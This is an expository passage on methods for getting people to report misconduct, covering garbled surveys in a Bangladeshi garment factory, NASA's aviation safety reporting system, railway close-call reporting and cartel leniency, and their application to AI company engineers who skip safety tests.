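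For *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), 47 volunteers in AI, physics and medicine described up to three kinds of misconduct or questionable practice that they had observed, encountered or suspected were common in their field. They didn't have to admit to any misconduct of their own. Their answers can help researchers decide what to ask about, but they can't show how common any practice is because they mix observations with suspicions.

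Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in machine learning and language processing in 2022 and again in 2024. They found that attitudes to reproducibility were gradually improving, according to *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Attitudes are safer to discuss than conduct, and a researcher can sincerely support reproducibility while leaving failed runs out of a paper.

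The checklist in that title does ask researchers about their own work. It has 23 questions about responsible practice, and authors must answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each. But they want a conference to accept their paper, and the organisers know who they are, so an author who neglected something has an obvious reason not to answer "no". The answers are useful as commitments that others can check against the paper, but they are a poor way to estimate how many authors neglect these practices.

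A survey of machine-learning researchers could avoid the main weakness of the Dutch study by randomly assigning people to answer either directly or through die-based randomized response. It would need a huge sample to study rare offences. If 2% of people admitted to fabricating results when asked directly and randomized response gave an estimate of 4%, each group would need about 3,700 people for the difference to be twice its standard error. Common practices would need far smaller groups, of about 300 people each if 25% admitted directly to reporting only their best run and randomized response gave an estimate of 35%.

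## A factory experiment that protected reporters by altering answers at random

Frightened employees can defeat randomized response by refusing to say "yes" when the method tells them to. If they all refuse, any "yes" must be genuine, and the method no longer protects whoever gave it. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) predicts that people who fear retaliation will treat randomized response just like a direct question. Garbling, in which the survey system does the randomizing, worked better than direct questions in the paper's laboratory experiments. A 2019 version of the paper concluded that garbling should keep working after people learn how it operates.

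The first test outside a laboratory took place at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, where researchers asked workers about harassment by their supervisors. Because the workers were describing what someone else had done to them, the results are evidence about fear of retaliation in factories, not about self-incrimination or AI companies.

### How threats can keep complaints at zero

The idea behind the experiment comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019). In the paper's model, a company wants to stop a supervisor from misbehaving but has to rely on a worker's reports. The supervisor can threaten to retaliate against the worker if the company steps in.

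If the company acts only on complaints, its action reveals to the supervisor that the worker complained. The supervisor can threaten to punish every complaint, and if the threat works, he never has to carry it out. The company then receives no complaints and sees no retaliation, just as it would if the supervisor had done nothing wrong. Responding more strongly to complaints doesn't help, and in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, companies that respond too strongly end up receiving none.

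Random false complaints make a threat of retaliation harder to use. Suppose a supervisor has 50 workers, all too frightened to complain, and the company randomly records ten of them as complaining anyway. If he punishes all ten, he punishes people who obeyed him, and silence protects workers less because it now carries a 20% chance of punishment instead of none. If he stops punishing recorded complaints, workers can complain safely.

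### What a garbled "yes" reveals

Suppose that a company surveys 1,000 employees and its system changes 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If 28% of the records say "yes", the company can work out how many people really said so:

prevalence = (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 10%.

This assumes that everyone answered truthfully. Of the 280 recorded "yes" answers, employees gave 100, and the system created the other 180 by changing some of the 900 "no" answers. The chance that an employee actually gave a particular recorded "yes" is therefore 100 in 280, or about 36%. A recorded "no" is always real, because the system never changes a "yes" to a "no".

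Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, use a simple model to show why this could persuade a victim to speak. In a slightly simplified version, she reports if

B + (1 − g)(S − Lq) ≥ 0.

B is the personal satisfaction she gets from reporting, and S is the value she places on the company having a record of the harassment. L is the loss she would expect from retaliation if a recorded complaint were certain to be hers, allowing for the chance that nobody leaks it. The garbling rate is g, and q is the chance that a recorded complaint is genuine.

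If B is 1, S is 2 and L is 6, the total under direct questioning is 1 + 2 − 6 = −3, so she stays silent. With 20% garbling and a q of 36%, the total rises to about 0.9, so she reports. Most of the change comes from the lower q, which makes retaliation against her less likely. The protection is weaker where complaints are common. If half of all workers complained, q would be 83% and the total would fall to −1.4.

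As with randomized response, more randomness protects people better but makes the estimate less precise. The table assumes that 10% of employees answer "yes" before any answers are altered. The last column shows how far the random changes would typically move the estimate in a survey of 300 people.

| "No" answers changed to "yes" | Records that say "yes" | Chance that a "yes" is real | Typical error in the estimate |
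|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 0 points |
| 1% | 10.9% | 92% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 14.5% | 69% | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 28% | 36% | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 55% | 18% | 5.5 points |

The company can reduce this error by fixing the number of automatic "yes" records in advance instead of drawing each one separately. With exactly 60 in a survey of 300 people, the typical error at the 20% rate falls from 2.7 points to 0.9. Boudreau and colleagues used this approach, which they call blocking. They acknowledge that it protects workers less if the data leak, because anyone who knows the fixed number can tell when there are more complaints than the system created.

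### The survey

The manufacturer employed more than 25,000 workers. Its senior managers wanted to hear about workers' experiences, and they let the researchers survey two of its plants. According to the study's registration, *Survey Design for Sensitive Information in Organizations*, the work ran from September to November 2021.

Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute called workers outside working hours and arranged to speak when the workers had privacy. The researchers tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245, or 63%. They could not reach most of the others, probably often because the factory had old phone numbers. They dropped 101 interviews by one interviewer who did not follow the procedure for recording garbled answers, and one worker who was under 18, which left 2,143 people. About 81% were women, while 93% of managers at the plants were men.

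The interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each of these, they read out a list of examples and asked for a single "yes" or "no", so workers did not have to say which acts had happened.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three changes to the survey:

- In the garbled groups, the system recorded two answers in every ten as "yes" whatever the worker said. The interviewers explained this beforehand and told workers that a real "yes" would always count.
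- In some groups, interviewers spent extra time building rapport by chatting about family and hobbies.
- In some groups, they did not ask for the worker's production line or supervisor's name.

The comparison group had none of these changes. The researchers promised everyone confidentiality, so any effect of garbling was in addition to any effect of that promise.

### What the workers reported

The table shows the share of workers who reported each type of harassment. The garbled figures are estimates of how many workers really said "yes", after subtracting the automatic "yes" answers. The last column adjusts for differences between the groups, so it does not exactly match the gap between the other columns.

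| | Direct question, comparison group | Direct question, all groups | Garbled, all groups | Estimated effect of garbling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 8.7% | 13.5% | +4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | +4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% | +4.8 points |

All three effects were statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues report them as increases of 45%, 290% and 271%, but the two larger percentages are calculated from very small starting figures. In a comparison group of about 400 people, 1.5% is about six workers. Reports of physical harassment tripled when measured against all the direct-question groups.

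Building rapport and leaving out identifying questions had little clear effect on their own. Rapport raised reports of sexual harassment by 1.9 points and lowered reports of physical harassment by 0.9, but chance could easily explain both changes. It may have increased reporting among women and reduced it among men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Leaving out the questions about teams and supervisors raised reports of physical harassment by almost 3 points, a borderline result, and barely changed reports of the other two types.

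These measures may work better when combined with garbling. Reporting rates for each type of harassment were roughly 7 to 9 percentage points higher in the group that had garbling, a short rapport-building chat and no identifying questions than in the comparison group. Garbling without the other two measures did not increase reports of threats. Trust plausibly matters because workers have to believe that the system will garble their answers as promised, but the evidence for a combined effect was statistically significant only for threats.

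The company's own complaint channels would have shown much less harassment than the survey with garbling. Among workers who reported harassment when asked directly, 43% of those who had been threatened, 52% of those who had been physically harassed and 68% of those who had been sexually harassed said they had also told the factory. Boudreau and colleagues calculate from these answers that the company would have known of physical harassment against about 1% of workers, compared with the 5.7% who reported it with garbling.

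The survey also found that the problem extended beyond a few supervisors. On 40% of teams, at least one worker reported sexual harassment. A second worker reported it on only 8% of those teams, so the researchers warn that a company that waits for two complaints could miss most cases. That conclusion needs some caution because the figures rely on about seven interviews per team, while the average team had 53 workers. If 7.7% of an average team had been sexually harassed, there would be about four victims, most of whom the researchers would not have interviewed.

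### Whether the extra reports were true

Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody falsely said "yes". Confusion could still have led some people to do so, as may have happened when researchers used the crosswise model to ask about organ transplants. The error in that survey was larger than the gains from garbling.

The researchers asked workers two questions to check whether they understood the system, and 8.8% of workers in the garbled groups got at least one wrong. Those workers were slightly more likely to report harassment. When the researchers counted all of them as having said "no", garbling still raised reports of each type by 3.5 to 3.9 points. Confusion among these workers therefore doesn't explain most of the increase.

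They also checked whether some workers might have falsely accused supervisors to take their jobs. Factories usually require supervisors to have eight years of schooling, so such accusations should be more common among workers with at least that much. They found no consistent pattern. In one of six comparisons, garbling raised reports of sexual harassment by 10 points among better-educated women and not at all among other women, as the theory predicts. One such result in six could be due to chance.

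Another possibility is that workers responded to reassurance rather than to the garbling itself. Only the garbled groups heard the interviewer say that the system made it "safe to report an issue". Boudreau and colleagues also asked everyone a direct question about supervisors obstructing requests for leave. Workers in the garbled groups were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests that they had not simply become more trusting. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

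*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger study, planned to survey 5,377 workers at three to five factories. It would compare direct questions with garbling rates of 1% and 20%, and give all the groups reassurances that were as similar as possible. Garbling at 1% gives a worker who answers "yes" little cover, so if reports were equally common at both rates, workers could not be relying on the exact odds, though they might still value having any excuse at all. The researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents at the factory and compare the answers with newspaper reports. This would give them a garbled question with a roughly known answer, which the first study lacked. The study's registry entry (Boudreau, 2026) lists the end of March 2026 as the planned finish, but the team does not appear to have published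 results.

### How much a company can do with a doubtful complaint

The uncertainty that protects workers also limits how a company can respond to a complaint. At the rates in the factory, only about 29% of recorded complaints of sexual harassment were real. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary, suggests that a company could send the supervisor to a training seminar, review the supervisor more thoroughly or move the worker to a new team. Dismissing the supervisor would require further investigation.

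Milder responses may have an advantage. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) studied a different model, in which several potential victims decide whether to report the same person. They found that very severe punishments could make reports almost uninformative and crime more likely, partly because each victim's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. One remedy they propose is to punish offenders less severely. Boudreau and colleagues add that companies may avoid looking for strong evidence because such evidence could have damaging consequences they can't control.

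Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theory suggests introducing the system in two stages. The company first does very little with complaints and increases the garbling until workers are willing to speak. It then keeps the garbling at that level and gradually takes stronger action. The factory experiment covered only the first stage, since a complaint only changed the totals that executives saw. Nobody has yet shown that workers would answer as freely if a recorded complaint sent their supervisor to training.

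If a company repeats the survey and redraws the automatic answers each time, an employee who always says "yes" gradually loses protection. In the 10% example, two "yes" records in a row would be real 74% of the time, and three in a row 93%. The company could instead give each employee the same automatic answer in every survey, but then it would have to keep a permanent list of who received one.

### The objection to false records

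Garbling means knowingly recording complaints that nobody made. Some will be against supervisors who have harassed no one, and a company that acts on individual records will treat those supervisors as suspects. A worker who said "no" might also face retaliation for a complaint they never made.

Boudreau and colleagues respond mainly with evidence about the workers. No worker in the garbled groups broke off the interview, and these workers were no less likely than others to take part in another one two weeks later. Their mental health and job satisfaction were slightly better than other workers', but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the company did not act on individual records, so these workers never faced the consequences of a false complaint. The results might have been different if it had.

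The researchers reply that the response to a supervisor's record should be mild and that everyone should know how the system works. A training seminar does little harm to an innocent supervisor, especially if colleagues understand that the system creates many of the complaints. The argument is much weaker if complaints affect promotions, which the researchers also say would attract malicious reports. Companies could reduce the unfairness by judging supervisors on their team's total instead of individual records. If the system creates exactly two complaints for every ten workers, two recorded complaints from a team of ten are no more than any innocent supervisor would have.

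In the plan for the later study, Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that a higher garbling rate puts more workers' names next to complaints, which could lead to retaliation if someone leaked them. They therefore planned to ask workers whether they preferred direct questions or garbling, and which garbling rate they would choose.

### Using garbling at an AI company

The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a survey in which an outside organisation asked engineers whether a manager had pressed them to skip a required safety test, then randomly altered some of the answers before passing them on. As in the factory, an engineer who answered "yes" would be accusing someone else and would mainly need protection from that person. Engineers would probably find the system easier to understand than the garment workers did, who had an average of 6.7 years of schooling. Many might also be less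 willing to trust that it would protect them.

In the factory, a false record accused the supervisor rather than the worker who answered. If a survey asked engineers whether they had skipped a test themselves, a false record would accuse the engineer who answered. If 30 of 300 engineers said "yes", randomly changing 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" would add about 54 false confessions, harming innocent engineers to protect guilty ones.

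The uncertainty also protects self-reporters only if nobody checks. A worker who complains of harassment is helped by an investigation that confirms her complaint, but an engineer who confesses is incriminated by one. If an AI company keeps logs of its tests and obtains the individual answers, it can find all 30 engineers who skipped a test by searching the work of the 84 marked "yes" instead of all 300. The engineers would therefore need protection from their employer as well as from their manager. The employer could agree never to receive individual answers, or it could promise leniency.

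The method also works better in larger groups. The two plants had 7,727 workers between them, but only five people might know about a skipped test. If exactly one of the five receives an automatic "yes" and one other person gives a real one, the company will see two "yes" answers. A manager who knows how the system works can then tell that each of those two people has a 50% chance of being the one who spoke up. With 50 engineers and a fixed number of automatic answers, the random changes would typically shift a 10% estimate by only about 2 points, so a department could get a useful figure without identifying anyone.

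Even an accurate figure would leave out most of what the company needs to know. It's easy to randomly change a "yes" or "no", but hard to generate a believable false account of which test an engineer skipped, on which model, and why. If a company learned that 10% of its engineers had skipped a test, it would know it had a problem, but it would still need some of them to come forward before it could identify which models it had released untested.

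## Immunity for self-reports in aviation and cartel enforcement

The engineer who skipped a test is often the only person who can explain why it didn't run. Immunity would give that engineer a reason to come forward, and US authorities have offered versions of it in other fields for decades. Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA can avoid a fine or a suspension, and the first company to confess to fixing prices can avoid prosecution. No AI company has a comparable record, so the evidence here comes from aviation, railways and business crime.

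### Why pilots would not confess to the regulator

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

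The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, launched a reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported incidents promptly, except in serious cases such as crimes, accidents and reckless flying. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980) explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that people who had contributed to the FAA's earlier work on near misses believed the agency had manipulated or omitted their data. The FAA had also offered immunity in a near-miss scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971. When it withdrew the immunity, reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme.

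The FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Billings, who managed the project, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter, and Eisenbraun cites congressional testimony that the volume rose about tenfold when NASA took over. The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. NASA's involvement is a likelier cause, although the aviation organisations also dropped their opposition and encouraged members to take part. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's acceptance that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the programme.

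Reynard, a former director of the system, distinguishes two kinds of protection in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Use immunity stops the regulator from using a report against the person who made it, while transactional immunity spares that person a penalty for the violation itself. Reynard thinks a reporting system could start without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

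A hypothetical example shows why it matters who receives the report. A pilot drifts off the assigned altitude and would face a 60-day suspension if the FAA found out. The chance of that is 10%, so staying silent means an expected suspension of six days. The pilot believes that confessing to the FAA, even with a waiver, would be as bad as a ten-day suspension because inspectors would watch every later flight, so silence is better than telling the FAA. If the pilot tells NASA instead, the FAA learns nothing from the report, and the pilot faces the extra scrutiny only if the FAA finds out some other way. With the same waiver, the expected harm is then equivalent to a one-day suspension, so reporting to NASA is better than staying silent.

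### What happens to a report

The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper, with an identification strip at the top for their name and contact details. Two NASA analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the responsible authorities with the pilot's name still attached. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, the analysts remove identifying details and alert an organisation that can fix the problem.

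An analyst may also call the pilot with questions. In 1979, about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete the names of people and companies, combine reports about the same event, and put selected reports in a public database. NASA destroys the original reports.

A report to ASRS is confidential at first and later becomes anonymous. NASA keeps the pilot's name only long enough to ask questions, so it cannot leak the name or hand it over afterwards. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current official guidance, records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA also bars the system's staff from working for the FAA or an airline while they work on the system.

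The pilot needs the returned strip only if the FAA learns about the altitude error from another source, such as an air traffic controller. The FAA can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
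- The FAA has not found the pilot responsible for another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Pilots can send NASA as many reports as they like, but they can use the FAA's penalty waiver only about once every five years, because a recorded violation counts against them the next time even if the FAA waived the penalty.

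Someone who broke a rule on purpose gets less protection. The FAA still can't use the report against them, unless it concerns a crime or an accident, but it can punish the violation if it finds out independently. Under the same terms, an engineer who knowingly skipped a safety test could report it without the report being used as evidence, but could still be punished if an auditor later discovered the missing test.

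### The fight over the waiver in 1979

Under the original, broader waiver, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved in an incident if anyone had reported it in time. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver while keeping reports confidential. He argued that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another."

Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. On those figures, immunity blocked about a quarter of the cases. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

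The scheme's supporters disputed the damage. John Burton, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, found that in about 28% of the halted cases the FAA had missed a 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. He blamed faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. Those pilots still escaped punishment because of the waiver, but the FAA could have solved much of the problem without abolishing it. NASA's managers also examined about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those cases, the waiver did not apply, for example because the pilot had acted deliberately.

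Bond expected reporting to survive the loss of immunity because observers or third parties had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. But the head of the air traffic controllers' union warned that controllers would be reluctant to describe an incident fully if doing so could get a colleague or a pilot into trouble. If the union head was right, Bond overlooked that immunity for people who make mistakes also encourages witnesses to report them.

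The two sides compromised. From July 1979 the waiver protected only people who filed their own report, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. In return, the ban on using reports for enforcement became a formal regulation. Reynard believes that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

The compromise also made report counts from before and after the change hard to compare. One report used to protect both pilots in a cockpit, but now each pilot has a reason to file. As a result, 1,000 incidents that once produced 1,000 reports could produce 2,000 without any change in safety.

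### Two million reports and no error rate

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month when it began. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Reynard, writing when the system was 19 years old, found that people described human error in more than 70% of reports and were usually frank about their own mistakes.

NASA nevertheless warns that voluntary reports are not a random sample of incidents and can't show how common a problem is. It also doesn't check their accuracy, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The annual totals show why the warning is needed. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is little evidence of how carefully people flew. By 2023 the number had recovered to 106,087, a surge NASA called a sign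 of a healthy safety culture, as reported in AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Perhaps it was, but the total was still slightly below the 2019 total, and the return of normal traffic could account for most of the rise.

The mix of reporters has changed even more. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5% of the reports in the late 1970s, but only 3% in February 2026. The FAA now has a separate safety programme for controllers, and those it covers can't use the ASRS waiver, which probably explains much of the drop. If an AI company opened a second reporting channel, reports through the first could fall in a similar way.

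The waiver also encourages people to report minor errors as insurance. In AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, a lawyer for the pilots' association describes recommending the forms to anyone who will listen. This makes the number of reports even harder to interpret, but individual reports can still reveal a danger without showing how often it occurs. For example, two pilots separately told NASA that controllers near Las Vegas had assigned them an altitude of 3,500 feet in an area where terrain might be in the way. One had asked at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

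### Close calls on the railways

US railways adapted NASA's system, and their regulator tried to measure whether it improved safety. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began testing the Confidential Close Call Reporting System in 2007 and made it permanent in 2014, according to FRA (2026). Workers report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names. A team of union, management and FRA representatives then looks for causes and proposes corrections.

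The railway waiver also binds the employer, which is the difference from aviation most relevant to AI staff. The FAA's promise covers only the FAA's own penalties, but according to NASA, railway workers can gain protection from discipline by their company as well as enforcement by the FRA. The company, the regulator and worker representatives agree on the conditions at each site.

The first trials took place at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. Reilly (2017), in a presentation for the FRA, reported these changes:

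| | Change with close-call reporting |
|---|---|
| Derailments across the system | Down 16%, or about 7.7 a year |
| Derailments at the largest yard | Down 31%, or about 1.4 a year |
| Transportation injuries | Down 18% |
| Disciplinary hearings | Down 39% |

Derailments are a much better measure than reports, because a railway usually notices a derailment whether or not anyone confesses. The fall in disciplinary hearings is harder to interpret, because workers may have broken fewer rules, or the waiver may have spared them hearings for the same number of violations.

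Some of the numbers are also small. A fall of 31%, or 1.4 a year, implies that the largest yard started with about 4.5 derailments a year. Over five years, that would be about 23 derailments before the change and 16 afterwards, and chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly a quarter of the time. The system-wide fall, from about 48 a year to 40, is less likely to be due to chance, but new equipment or training could have contributed.

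Evaluators found that safety culture improved at all four sites, while derailments fell at three, disciplinary hearings at two and injuries at one. To protect the companies' confidentiality, FRA did not identify individual sites in the findings, which makes it hard for outsiders to look for other explanations. The trials introduced confidential reporting, protection from discipline and joint problem-solving at the same time, so they can't show how much the protection from discipline achieved by itself.

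### The race to confess to a cartel

Pilots mostly report lapses of attention, but companies that fix prices do so on purpose. They form a cartel by secretly agreeing to charge more than they could if they competed. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and executives can go to prison for it.

In August 1993 the Department of Justice revised its leniency policy for cartels. The first company to confess avoids criminal charges if it stops taking part, cooperates fully and compensates victims where possible. A company that led the cartel or forced others to join can't qualify. Officials had previously decided case by case, but the revision made leniency automatic for a qualifying company that came forward before an investigation began, and possible for one that came forward later. Department officials later said that applications rose from about one a year to at least one a month.

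Because only the first company to confess avoids the fine, each has to worry about what the others will do. Suppose two companies fix prices, and each would be fined $100 million if convicted. Investigators have a 10% chance of finding the cartel without help. If one company confesses when the other would have stayed silent, it gives up $30 million in profits.

A company that completely trusts its partner not to confess will stay silent, because silence has an expected cost of $10 million and confessing costs $30 million. If it knows that its partner is about to confess, staying silent means a $100 million fine, while racing to confess first gives it an even chance of escaping the fine, for an expected cost of $50 million. Confessing becomes the better choice once the company thinks the chance that its partner will confess is above about 29%. A rumour that someone has called a lawyer can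 raise a company's estimate above that level and so end the cartel, even if investigators know nothing about it.

A company could set up the same kind of race between two researchers who agreed to drop an unfavourable result. But an engineer who skips a test alone has no partner who might confess first, and such violations are the most likely to stay hidden. Rewarding only the first confession would also give colleagues a reason to distrust each other, and would leave the others little reason to add what they knew. ASRS avoids both problems by offering the waiver to everyone who files a report.

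The cartel policy also shows that people will confess to an authority that can punish them. Companies approach the Justice Department first even though it prosecutes cartels. They have lawyers to check the terms, and since 1993 they have been able to predict what they will receive. An engineer deciding whether to trust a company's general promise to be forgiving has no lawyer to check it and can't predict the outcome.

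### Telling better detection from fewer cartels

If authorities discover more cartels after a leniency policy begins, they may have become better at finding them, or companies may have formed more of them. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, distinguished between these explanations by looking at how the number of discoveries changed over time.

The method works because cartels last for years. If leniency makes them easier to detect, the authorities will quickly uncover many that already exist. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries will later fall below their original level because there are fewer cartels left to find.

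As a simplified example, suppose companies form ten new cartels a year and the authorities discover 10% of active cartels each year. If cartels end only when they are discovered, the number of active cartels will settle at 100, with ten discoveries a year. The table shows what happens if detection improves by 62%, if cartel formation falls by 59%, or if both happen.

| | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries per year in the long run | Active cartels in the long run |
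|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Better detection only | 16.2 | 10 | 62 |
| Fewer new cartels only | 10 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Both | 16.2 | 4.1 | 25 |

Better detection alone causes a temporary rise in discoveries, and deterrence alone causes a gradual decline. Only the two together make discoveries rise and then fall below the old level, which in this example happens in the sixth year. Anyone who judged the policy after one year would see 62% more discoveries and might conclude that price-fixing was getting worse.

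Miller found that the number of US cartel cases over two decades rose and then fell below its old level. He estimated that the policy raised the detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%, as shown in the table. He estimated both rates indirectly, using a model in which industries move by chance between competition and collusion and the rates change only when the policy begins.

Other changes in the same years could have affected the pattern. Congress had raised the maximum corporate fine in 1990, which might have deterred some cartels even without leniency. The Justice Department also focused more on large international cartels in the 1990s. If those cases took more staff, the department might have uncovered fewer cartels even if just as many existed. The early rise fits leniency well because it came soon after the policy changed, but the later fall has more possible causes.

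An AI company would have trouble using this method on skipped tests. A cartel can be discovered at any time until it ends, and in the simplified example every cartel is eventually discovered, so in the long run the number of discoveries equals the number of new cartels. A skipped test is a single event that may never be discovered, so leniency could permanently raise the number of reports even if engineers skipped fewer tests. The company would need test logs or another independent record to see that fewer tests were being skipped.

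### Does immunity excuse wrongdoing?

Immunity could tempt people to take less care, or to break a rule and confess only if somebody notices. The three schemes limit these risks in different ways.

| | Aviation | Railways | Cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | NASA | NASA | Justice Department |
| Who can get a waiver | Everyone who files a report and meets the conditions | Workers who meet their site's conditions | The first company, and employees who cooperate with it |
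| Deliberate violations | No waiver | Depends on the site's agreement | Waiver available |
| Time limit | Ten days | Depends on the site's agreement | Before any other member, and promptly after discovery |
| What the waiver leaves in place | A recorded violation and possible discipline by the employer | Depends on the site's agreement | Lawsuits by victims |

The aviation conditions answer the objection fairly well. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, which pilots can't plan, and the ten-day limit prevents them from waiting months to see whether anyone noticed. They also can't keep relying on the waiver, because they lose it after the first recorded violation. Bond's complaint about blank forms shows that people still try to protect themselves, but a pilot who files too many reports mostly just gives NASA more to read.

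These conditions also exclude some of the people an AI company would most like to hear from, such as an engineer who deliberately skips a test to meet a launch date.

If Miller's estimates are right, a cartel authority can forgive deliberate violations and still deter them. But leniency works partly because the other cartel members still face punishment and no member can be sure of confessing first. Neither condition holds when one engineer breaks a rule alone. A company that forgave a first deliberate violation would therefore need another limit, such as requiring the engineer to report it before the model's release. The engineer would then gain little from skipping a test, since the company would still have time to run it.

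### Proposals for AI

Kris Shrishak, in *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023), proposed using aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide for AI. He wanted incentives for the developers, designers and deployers of AI systems to report near misses. Those terms could mean companies or the people who work for them, so it is unclear whether the proposal would help an individual engineer.

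*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and offers a framework for choosing among designs. It separates two decisions that also mattered to pilots in 1975, which are whether reporters are anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator or another body.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes more specifically that AI companies offer legal safe harbours to outside researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws. This would protect individual researchers, including some whose testing would otherwise break a company's terms of use, but not an employee who reported skipping an internal test.

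California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and allows fines if they don't. It does not offer leniency to an employee whose mistake contributed to the incident. If California added a safe harbour for companies that report on time, the company would avoid a penalty but could still dismiss that employee.

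In aviation, ASRS protects individuals, while FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) sets out a separate process for airlines, manufacturers and other businesses to disclose their own apparent violations. An AI scheme that copied only the business version could make companies more willing to tell the government what they knew, but it would not make their engineers more willing to report violations to the company.

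The railway scheme would be a better model for AI engineers, because they usually fear punishment from their employer. An outside body could receive the report, question the engineer and remove their name, and the company could promise in advance not to punish violations that met agreed conditions. Removing names helps protect pilots who report to NASA because thousands of flights are similar, but only a few people may know about a particular skipped test at an AI company. The promise would therefore have to protect engineers whom the company could easily identify.

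## What the law offers someone who reports a breach they took part in

US law offers AI company staff nothing like the waivers that pilots and cartel members can get by confessing. Staff have a constitutional right against self-incrimination, but it protects an engineer who skipped a safety test from little of what they have to fear.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. If an engineer volunteers a report, prosecutors can use it because nobody forced the engineer to make it. The right also applies only to the risk of criminal punishment, so a witness in a civil lawsuit can't refuse to answer just because the truth would get them fired. Skipping a company's own test is rarely a crime, so the right rarely covers questions about it.

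Government employees have somewhat more protection than private employees when their employer questions them. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), police officers had to choose between answering questions about fixing traffic tickets and losing their jobs. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use their answers against them. A private AI company can generally make the same threat, fire anyone who refuses to answer, and give prosecutors any answers it gets.

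In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan had cause to dismiss two executives who refused interviews during a criminal investigation. The legal position can change if prosecutors effectively run the company's inquiry. In 2019 a federal judge found that the government had outsourced much of an investigation to Deutsche Bank's lawyers, and the judge treated a trader's interviews with those lawyers as compelled.

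### When the company's lawyer asks the questions

Before interviewing an employee, a company's lawyer normally gives an "Upjohn warning", named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The lawyer explains that they represent the company, not the employee. Legal privilege keeps the conversation confidential, but the privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up and pass the employee's words to the authorities without asking the employee.

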